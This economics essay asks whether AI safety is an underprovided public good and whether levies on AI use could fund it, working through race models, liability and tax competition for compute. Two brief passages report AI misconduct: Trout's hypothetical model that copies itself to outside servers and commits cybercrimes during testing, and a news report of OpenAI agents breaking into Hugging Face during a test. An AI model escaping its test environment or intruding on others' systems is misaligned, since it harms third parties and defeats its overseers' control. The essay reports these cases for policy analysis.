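# Underprovision of AI safety as a public good, and whether levies on AI use can correct it

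## What it means to call AI safety a public good

AI safety is work to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. It covers research on making systems behave as their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, filters that keep a model from helping with crimes, and the staff and equipment governments need to check this work. A public good, in economics, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Street lighting and national defense are the usual examples. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and governments usually respond by raising taxes to buy more. If AI safety is a public good, the same response may suit it, and governments would then have to decide what to tax.

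One proposal is to tax AI where people use it. The case for doing so has five steps:

1. Safety benefits people who do not pay for it.
2. Developers carry the cost of safety and collect only part of the benefit, so they spend too little on it.
3. Governments could make up the difference, but they also want to host compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that go into training and running AI systems). A government that fears losing compute keeps its taxes low and its rules light.
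4. Users move less than compute. A company can train a model abroad far more easily than its customers can emigrate.
5. A levy on use, due in the user's country, therefore does not drive compute away, and it could raise spending on safety to the amount that is worth its cost to everyone together.

These steps come from separate literatures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, covers the first three: companies have weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls on third parties, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, countries face the same trade-off with one another, and firms may relocate to avoid strict rules. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) covers the fourth. It proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text in which language models read and write and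 in which developers usually bill. Its reasons are economic, chiefly that countries without AI companies should get some of the revenue. The fifth step, which connects the tax to safety, is a conjecture. It requires that the money not move elsewhere and that somebody spend it on the right things. The first step holds for only some of the things people call safety, though it looks like the most certain of the five.

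### Public goods, externalities and the efficient amount

A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lays out the four combinations of these two tests, starting from the theory of public spending that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Food and clothing are private goods because what one person eats nobody else can eat, and the shop can refuse a customer who does not pay. A streaming service is a club good, since one more viewer takes nothing from the others but the company can lock out anyone without a subscription. Fish in the open sea are hard to fence off but easy to use up. Street lighting passes both tests, so it is a public good.

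An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, with factory smoke among his examples, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies his analysis to AI. Externalities and public goods overlap but are not the same. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian imposes an externality on one person without affecting a public good. Smoke over a whole city is an externality that also spoils a public good, clean air.

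The distinction matters because externalities and public goods need different remedies, while private goods need none. For an externality, a government can charge whoever causes the harm an amount equal to the harm, which economists call a corrective or Pigouvian tax. For a public good, somebody has to pay for more of it to be provided.

How much more? For bread the answer is simple: each person buys until the next loaf is worth no more to them than its price. A unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount q is

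MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q),

where MB is the marginal benefit to each of n people, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is what that unit costs. Put in money, efficient provision is the amount at which one more dollar of spending yields one dollar of benefit, summed over everyone who benefits.

Take three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, whose houses stand below the same dam. An engineer charges $12 for an hour of inspection, and each hour makes a breach somewhat less likely. Nobody can inspect the dam for one house only. Each further hour has the following value to them:

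| Hour of inspection | Ana | Ben | Chen | All three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13 | $8 | $5 | $26 | $12 |
| Second | $9 | $6 | $3 | $18 | $12 |
| Third | $6 | $4 | $2 | $12 | $12 |
| Fourth | $3 | $2 | $1 | $6 | $12 |

The efficient amount is three hours, because the third hour is worth exactly its cost to the three of them together, and the fourth is worth only half its cost. If each person decides separately, they get one hour. Ana pays for the first hour, which is worth $13 to her, but not for a second, which would cost $12 and be worth only $9 to her. Ben and Chen pay nothing and benefit from the hour Ana bought, which economists call free-riding.

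Suppose the village now charges Ana $12, Ben $8 and Chen $4, and buys the two missing hours. Those hours are worth $15 to Ana, $10 to Ben and $5 to Chen, so they come out ahead by $3, $2 and $1. This is the case for a compulsory levy, but to set these charges the village has to know how much each person values the hours. If Ben's bill depends on how much he says he values the inspection, he has a reason to understate that value.

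### Three places to levy a tax

Suppose an investor who lives in the United States owns a data center in Norway, and a student in Greece subscribes to a chatbot that runs on it. A source-based tax applies where production takes place, so Norway collects it, perhaps as a charge on the data center's electricity. A residence-based tax applies where a person or owner lives, wherever the income arises. The United States taxes the investor's profit if the tax is based on the owner's residence, and Greece taxes the student if it is based on the user's. A destination-based tax applies where the buyer is, wherever the seller makes the product, so Greece collects it on the student's subscription. The levy on use in step five is a destination-based charge on AI services, which a government can measure by tokens, price or revenue.

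If Norway doubles its charge, the operator can serve the student in Greece from Iceland instead. Norway then collects nothing, while Greece collects the same amount as before. *Position: Token Taxes* bases its case on this difference. A company can respond to a higher corporate tax by running its models in low-tax data centers, but a token tax depends on where the customer is billed. Faivre and Cen see the same weakness in taxes on a data center's water or power, which may lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction. They also distinguish between who pays the tax and who bears its cost, since Greece may bill the developer, which may then raise the student's price.

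### Sorting the parts of safety

"AI safety" covers very different things, and the two tests give different results for each. But people who call it a public good usually mean all of it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, makes the claim in a single unqualified sentence. In September 2024, a group of leading scientists from China and the West met in Venice and asked the world to recognize AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, collects this and similar statements.

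| Part of safety | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider shut out non-payers? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public good |
| Safeguards inside one developer's model | No | No, where they protect strangers to the sale | Reduction of an externality |
| Government testing capacity | Staff time, yes; published results, no | Staff time, yes; published results, no | Public good in its results only |
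| Avoidance of a catastrophe | No | No | Public good |
| Reliability that customers pay for | Hardly | Yes | Private good in practice |

A paper that explains how to find a hidden flaw in a model is as useful to the tenth laboratory that reads it as to the first, and its writers cannot charge any of them for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because others can copy them. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies this argument to safety, and proposes that laboratories release small copies of their large models so that outsiders can do research that carries over to the originals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar argument about exploratory safety research, which looks for new methods instead of refining old ones. The costs of this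 research come up front, and competitors benefit from the results. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, presents the resulting shortfall as something to "strongly suspect", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

A safety finding becomes a public good when it is published. If a laboratory keeps the finding to itself, it is closer to a club good, at least until it leaks. This is also true of training data that makes models safer, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* gives as an example of something each developer would rather let another collect. The researchers' hours and the compute they need are ordinary scarce resources. A government that pays for safety research without requiring publication may get very little of the public good for its money.

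A safeguard inside one developer's model can reduce an externality without contributing to a public good. When a developer trains its model to refuse requests for sexual images of real people, the safeguard protects people who might otherwise have appeared in them, not customers, and leaves the customers who wanted the images worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses such images to illustrate a market failure in which victims suffer harm that is not reflected in the cost of the product. The safeguard therefore reduces an externality, often one that falls on a single identifiable person. Refusing to help build a pathogen also reduces an externality, but it protects everyone, so it contributes to a public good as well. That contribution may be small, because a criminal refused by one model can try another, and, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, one company's strong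 security gives limited protection while its competitors deploy vulnerable systems.

Government testing capacity is only partly a public good. Testers who spend October on one company's model are not available for another's, and a government can turn a developer away or keep its findings secret. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that specialized expertise and institutional capacity may be rivalrous, meaning that one user's gain is another's loss. The published result of a test meets both of Samuelson's criteria for a public good, as does a testing method that other governments can copy. Testing capacity has a more direct link to a levy than any other part of safety does. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for AI taxes (to correct harmful activity, to redistribute costs and gains, and to fund regulatory capacity), and the third means paying for monitoring, audits and expert staff.

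Avoiding a catastrophe is the purest case of a public good. If a disaster that would have struck a whole continent does not happen, everyone there is spared, whether or not they paid to prevent it. Blomquist and colleagues group it with a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. Safety spending buys a lower probability of catastrophe, and Samuelson's condition applies to that reduction. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 million of extra testing lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected benefit is $1 million, so the testing just pays for itself. A developer that would lose $50 billion in the disaster has an expected gain of only $50,000 from the same testing, so it will not pay $1 million for it if it considers only its own finances. The prospect of its own losses can still restrain a developer. In the model in *Cooperating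 against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and evenly matched firms sometimes pause for that reason alone.

Nobody knows the real figures for this calculation. Faivre and Cen raise this objection to corrective taxes, which ideally equal the harm that an activity does to others, but it applies equally to public spending against catastrophe. A government can define the efficient amount in theory, but it has to guess that amount when it sets a budget.

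Another kind of safety is reliability. Language models sometimes present invented claims as facts, and Trout observes that this slows their adoption in high-stakes work such as core banking, so a firm that fixed the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Strictly speaking, a more reliable model is a club good, because a fix serves all subscribers at once. But the developer can charge for access, and that is what matters for how much reliability it provides. Public money for this kind of safety would mostly pay firms for work they already have good reason to do.

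### What the Oxford paper claims and doubts

Blomquist and colleagues, an international group from universities and policy institutes with two lead authors in Oxford, asked how far the idea of a global public good, one whose benefits cross borders, helps with AI. They make the standard economic argument that a company bears the full cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all of the benefit. Every company and state can therefore wait for someone else to pay, and total investment in safety falls short of what would be best for all of them. They expect safety knowledge to spread even when its owners would prefer otherwise, because AI researchers often post papers and code openly.

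They identify three layers of public goods: technical tools such as tests and protocols, scientific knowledge, and institutions such as rules for responding to incidents. They qualify all three, because states may want to keep tools to themselves, expertise is concentrated in a few places, and trained staff are scarce. They come close to saying that a safe outcome is a public good even though many of the means to it are not. They do not measure the size of the shortfall or recommend a tax or any other policy. They discuss their doubts at length, and several apply directly to a levy.

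The most damaging problem is that some safety work can also advance capabilities. Interpretability research, which tries to show how a model arrives at its outputs, can help supervisors, but it can also help engineers build stronger and riskier systems. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms avoid this problem, but that much research on making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend, and most improvements in reliability, do not. In terms of Samuelson's condition, a dollar spent on safety that also speeds up risky capabilities has a smaller total benefit than it seems to have, and conceivably a negative one. A fund that pays for safety would also give developers another reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety, a practice Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

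A second doubt is that calling AI safety a task for all humanity may understate the responsibility of the handful of companies and states that build the most advanced systems. A levy on use is open to this complaint because at least part of the money comes from users everywhere. Faivre and Cen partly answer it by pointing out that corrective taxes often work by raising prices for buyers, which reduces demand for the harmful activity. This answer helps only if the levy falls on the activity that causes the harm.

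Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies will spend less on finding advances if they must share every one. This applies more to rules that force publication than to grants that pay for it. They raise a separate concern about fairness between countries, which a levy on use might ease. Developing countries fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI, much as they feared for their industries in the climate negotiations. Under a destination-based levy, a country that builds no models still collects revenue from the models its people use. But each country would decide for itself whether to spend the money on safety. What that money can buy also depends on whether protection is determined by the weakest country's effort or by the sum of everyone's.

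### Do buyers already pay for safety?

One objection to step two of the argument is that customers dislike dangerous products, so an AI company that harms its customers will lose them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) partly supports this objection: a risky release can damage trust and reputation, which may give a company stronger long-run reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest.

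*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) develops this objection in a mathematical model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that put a chatbot on their websites. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies bargain over the access fee, and both can pay for more safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, so the market does supply safety on their side. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees do not fully compensate it for the gains from a safer language model. Tsoy proves these results for small, frequent errors and does not consider catastrophes. The mathematical model counts harm to outsiders only when it damages a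 firm's reputation or leads to a penalty.

Buyers pay for the part of AI safety that protects them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose failure can injure both passengers and pedestrians. A buyer will pay extra to protect the passengers, but not the pedestrians. Even this depends on whether buyers can tell that a product is safer, since a company has little reason to spend on safety that its customers cannot detect.

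Trout draws the same distinction for AI accidents in general. Market pressure does much to make developers prevent accidents that harm customers. It does much less when the victims are third parties, and liability law has to take its place. In one of Trout's examples, a model being tested before release copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought anything yet, so customer displeasure could not have made the developer more careful. Concern for reputation does not fill the gap either, because a disaster at one AI company would hurt the standing of all of them, and each has some reason to let the others pay to prevent it. Customers are like Ana in the village below the dam, who pays for the first hour.

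Nobody has shown how large the gap is in practice. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that the neglected risks are rare catastrophes. A difference in wording is weak evidence for that inference, and the survey records opinions about priorities, not spending. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the case for underinvestment rests mainly on theory and on evidence from other industries.

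Liability could shrink the gap without any levy. If developers had to pay for every injury their systems caused to strangers, their prices would reflect strangers' safety as well as customers'. According to the 2026 edition of the report, it is uncertain whether existing law can do this for AI, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. Companies also can't pay out more than they own, which matters a great deal in a catastrophe, though hardly at all when a chatbot gives bad advice.

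## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

A company with a monopoly on AI would still neglect the safety of strangers, because strangers do not pay for it. Competition makes this worse in three ways. A developer that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself. If it slows down, it may lose the market to them. If it pays for safety research, they can use the results for free. A tax can address one of these causes without affecting the other two, so the size of each matters.

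### The three causes

The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expresses it by asking when a developer would accept one more month of delay. Suppose there are N equal developers, and a catastrophe would ruin all of them. Let V be the fall in total hazard if everyone takes a month longer (for small amounts, this is nearly the same as the fall in the probability of catastrophe). Let r be the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its future value that a developer loses by waiting a month. Developers deciding together would accept the delay whenever V ≥ r. A developer that slows down alone lowers the total by only V/N, and it ignores what this is worth to its rivals. It accepts the delay only when V/N ≥ r, or

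V ≥ Nr.

With three developers, the benefit of waiting has to be three times as large before any of them slows down.

The contest is the race for the market position that may go to whoever arrives first. A month's head start improves one developer's odds, but if they all arrive a month earlier nobody's odds change, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. Write κ for how strongly a head start shifts the odds, and π for the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner. A developer deciding alone now accepts the delay only when

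V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Developers can meet this condition and race without being reckless or mistaken about the danger.

Developers would underfund safety research that also benefits their rivals even if they were not racing. Each developer funds research only until its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, MB₁(q) = MC(q), and so ignores the benefits to rivals that Samuelson's sum includes. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. The method is worth $20 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Trout lists spillovers and the race for market share as separate distortions in the AI industry, and either could affect a developer without the other.

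Spillovers can also make firms too slow to release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release a new system now or test it privately first. If the two systems are similar, each firm can learn whether its own is safe from the other's release, so each may wait for the other to release first. When private tests are poor, fewer firms release early than would be best for the two together. When tests are good and the first to release wins enough of the market, both firms instead release too soon.

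### Gan's model step by step

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies developers during a "takeoff period". This period starts with the first AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with the first that surpasses human scientists in every field.

1. Each developer divides its compute among customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so that i + x + s = 1. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.
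2. Capability grows with the compute spent on research, but four times the compute only doubles the pace. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period.
3. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. With 5 percent of compute on safety, a year adds about one unit.
4. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, equals (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S). Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one. One more year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.
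5. The hazard added up over all months is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means they spend more months at each level, exposed to its danger. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would not do it.

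Each developer picks one research share for the whole period, and picks the one that maximizes

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that the industry survives, and the second is the discount for arriving at date T. In the brackets, Π is the prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer keeps whether it wins or loses.

In Gan's model, three racing developers each put half their compute into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same capability research share for every developer to maximize their joint payoff. The rule cuts that share to 0.06 percent of compute, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months,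 the lowest probability it can achieve is 47 percent.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes other inputs, including the discount rate and the winner's share of the value. The 50 percent research share is also an input, because Gan sets κ to the value that makes racing developers choose it. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and calculates how strong the contest must be to produce one, so the calibration cannot confirm that developers race.

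### How much of the race comes from the contest

At the racing pace, a month of delay would lower total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality together explain why a developer would turn down a reduction of up to 0.75 points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Gan removes these causes one at a time to measure how each affects the risk.

| Case | Benefit at which a developer accepts a month's delay | Compute on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
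|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both causes | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share of the gap averages 65 percent over the two orders. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives every private advantage of speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

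The contest is the main cause only if the race is assumed to be very dangerous from the start. When Gan recalibrates the race to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, the contest accounts for none of the gap, because developers would put more than half their compute into research without it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a fast takeoff, where the risk should be higher, but they are low enough to cast doubt on the contest as the main cause.

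### Speed and safety budgets

Gan explains why developers go too fast, not why they spend too little on safety. The main calculation holds the safety share at 5 percent. If developers could choose that share, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, because the payoff formula gives no value to serving customers.

Gan tests the effect of imposing a larger safety share. With 25 percent of compute on safety, the risk under racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers offset part of the benefit by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share brings the risk down to 4.1 percent. Developers also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Extra safety spending still lowers the risk in all these cases, but anyone who sets a safety budget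 without accounting for the developers' response would overestimate the reduction.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each dollar that competition draws into speed leaves a dollar less for safety, so firms literally underspend on safety.

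### Do more rivals mean more risk?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competing developers spend too little on safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of the pool to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

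Gan gets the same result from a different experiment, in which each new developer brings its own compute. Two developers put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent risk. The risk rises to 75 percent with three developers and 81 percent with four.

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that two rivals are the worst case and adding more makes the race less reckless. In this model, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. A developer that was more careful than the rest would lose the prize without making anyone safer, so all end up equally lax. A developer that became even laxer would raise the whole industry's risk by itself. Its potential gain from doing so is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with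 three and 3/16 with four, because a small advantage has less effect on the chance of winning when there are more rivals. The result holds as long as each developer values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than any of these groups.

Gan and Polborn disagree because they make different assumptions about how the dangers combine. In Gan's main model, each of N developers contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so each feels less responsible when another joins. In Polborn's model, the developer that goes furthest is responsible for all of it. Gan also tries a version in which each developer's hazard stays fixed as others join. In that version, competitive pressure peaks at three developers and then weakens, much as Polborn would expect, but total risk keeps rising in the cases Gan calculates because there are more sources of danger. Both simply assume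 how the dangers combine, and for AI that may well depend on the kind of catastrophe.

### When two firms slow down without a government

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, offers more hope for voluntary restraint. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, and the risk rises as that firm moves further above it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

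The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing means that neither firm moves ahead of the safety threshold for good.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

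In one of the numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. If a firm slightly in the lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Once both firms are pacing, they continue because each expects the other to race forever if it starts racing itself.

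Gan, by contrast, concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold, mainly because the developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and so cannot watch each other and retaliate. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what the losers keep.

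The two models also differ on how better safety research affects a race. In Gan's model, it makes each month of delay less valuable, so developers go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress favors pacing, because a firm that stays behind the threshold gives up less growth when the threshold moves quickly. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, publicly funded safety research could make voluntary restraint easier as well as lower the risk directly. But firms in their model cannot pay for safety progress themselves, so the model cannot show whether they would spend too little on it.

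Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazard, where racing would be the rational response to a breach, firms then keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

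### What developers did in 2026

Developers did hold back at times in 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

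In February, however, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this from the contest, since the company gave up pausing in exactly the situations where it could lose its position by doing so. It also resembles the behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader sometimes waits and the firm behind always races.

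On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits their companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects them to race as fast as before, though the audits could lower the risk by raising safety effort. The auditors might also help with the secrecy problem if they told rivals how far each company had got, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

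This evidence doesn't show whether developers underinvest in safety. That would require knowing what they spend, what the spending achieves, and how much more would be worth its cost to everyone who benefits. A pause is evidence about speed, but a company can pause while spending little on safety or race while spending a lot. The two pauses were also short, and OpenAI's followed an accident, so concern about its own systems or reputation could explain that pause just as well as restraint toward rivals. Support for slowing down is equally hard to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to cut corners, while critics suspect established companies of wanting protection from newcomers. Either motive would produce the same public statements. Still, developers sometimes show restraint without a law requiring it, and at least one made its restraint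 depend on its lead over rivals.

### What a tax on harm would leave

Gan does not model a corrective tax, but the "contest only" case in the table shows the effect of a tax that charged each developer for the harm its speed does to the others. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent, which is about 60 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the race starts at a 25 percent risk, the same tax achieves about 80 percent of the common rule's reduction.

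A tax that also covered the public's losses would be far higher and would slow developers further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared disaster does not affect a race, because its harm is the same for every rival and cancels out of their decisions. A charge on only the developer creating the risk would not cancel out, but a government would have to collect it in advance, since no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

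The contest survives such a tax because a faster developer also has better odds of winning. Those better odds lower its rivals' chances, so this too is a harm to rivals, but governments do not normally tax companies for winning customers. To cancel this effect in Gan's model, the tax would have to take a further κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 percent of what the developer stands to gain, for each month it saves. Shrinking the prize would also help. When Gan halves the winner's share of the industry's value and leaves κ unchanged, research falls to 8.4 percent of compute and the risk to 48.7 percent. An ordinary profit tax would not have this effect, because it takes the same proportion from winners and losers and leaves π unchanged.

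Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about liability. They find that a single firm releases at the right time when liability makes it pay the same share of the harm as it collects of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm does, for example, the firm collects a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. With two firms, liability set in this way aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still release too early in trying to beat the other to market. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of moving first or, where that is impossible, regulate releases directly.

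A tax that shrinks developers' budgets could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are only a few firms, extra resources may improve safety, and a tax would take those resources away. A tax on compute alone might instead improve safety, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper compute lowers safety if the effort needed to make systems safe rises steeply enough with their performance.

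A charge on harm also does little about spillovers. It makes a safety finding worth more to the developer that funds it, but if five developers each owe tax on their own risks, each may still prefer that another do the research.

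## Why governments that compete for compute may provide too little safety

Governments could pay for the safety research that each developer leaves to the others, and could order developers to test more before a release. Both cost money, and if developers can avoid their share by moving compute abroad, a government that wants to host it has a reason to ask less of them. The economist Wallace Oates described this problem in 1972 for American towns that compete for business. He wrote that officials who want to keep taxes low for investors may stop spending while another dollar would still bring more than a dollar in benefits, especially on programs that do nothing for local firms. Wilson's 1999 survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, begins with that passage and traces how economists later developed the idea.

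The first formal models of tax competition appeared in 1986, one by Wilson and a simpler one by Zodrow and Mieszkowski. The simpler model, in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, concerns local property taxes on capital such as buildings and machines. Its results apply to AI only to the extent that compute behaves like that capital.

A country that feared losing compute would provide too little safety even if it received all the benefits of its own safety spending and rules. To separate this problem from the problem of benefits going to other countries, we assume for now that all the benefits stay at home. This is plainly false for published research and for preventing a global catastrophe.

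### What a safety dollar costs when compute pays for it

A simple model has many small, identical countries and a fixed world stock of compute, which its owners can place in any country. Each country also has a resource that cannot move, which Zodrow and Mieszkowski call land and Wilson calls labor. Residents own their country's land and an equal share of the world's compute. Each government's only revenue is a tax of t on each unit of compute within its borders.

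1. Owners place compute in a country until the last unit earns as much there after tax as it would elsewhere. If K is the amount of compute in the country, F′(K) is what the last unit produces and r is the return after tax in the rest of the world, then F′(K) = r + t.
2. The country is too small to change r. When it raises t, some compute leaves. Each unit that stays has more land and labor to work with and so produces more, and the outflow stops once that extra output covers the higher tax. The owners end up earning r, as before.
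3. The tax therefore falls on residents. Firms pay more for each unit of compute and have less left for rent and wages. If t rises by a small amount Δt, income from land and labor falls by K × Δt.
4. The treasury gains less than residents lose. It collects Δt more on every unit that stays, but it loses t on every unit that goes. Its revenue rises by K × Δt × (1 − ε), where ε is the percentage of the base lost per one percent rise in t.
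5. Each extra dollar of revenue thus costs residents 1/(1 − ε) dollars. A government that wants the best for them pays for safety only while the marginal benefit of another dollar is at least 1/(1 − ε).

Suppose a country hosts 1,000 megawatts of data centers, charges them $100,000 a year per megawatt, and has an ε of 0.25. If the government raises the charge by one percent, to $101,000, a quarter of one percent of the compute leaves, or 2.5 megawatts. Residents lose about $1 million in wages and rents. The treasury collects about $1 million more from the data centers that stay but loses $250,000 from those that left, so it has about $750,000 more to spend. Each added dollar of revenue therefore costs residents about $1.33, and a dollar of safety spending has to yield at least that much to be worth raising. The government will reject a testing program that yields $1.20 per dollar, even though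 the program would pass Samuelson's condition.

The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, and the hurdle depends heavily on it:

| Percentage of the base lost per one percent rise in the tax (ε) | Benefit a safety dollar must yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 |
| 0.10 | $1.11 |
| 0.25 | $1.33 |
| 0.50 | $2.00 |
| 0.75 | $4.00 |

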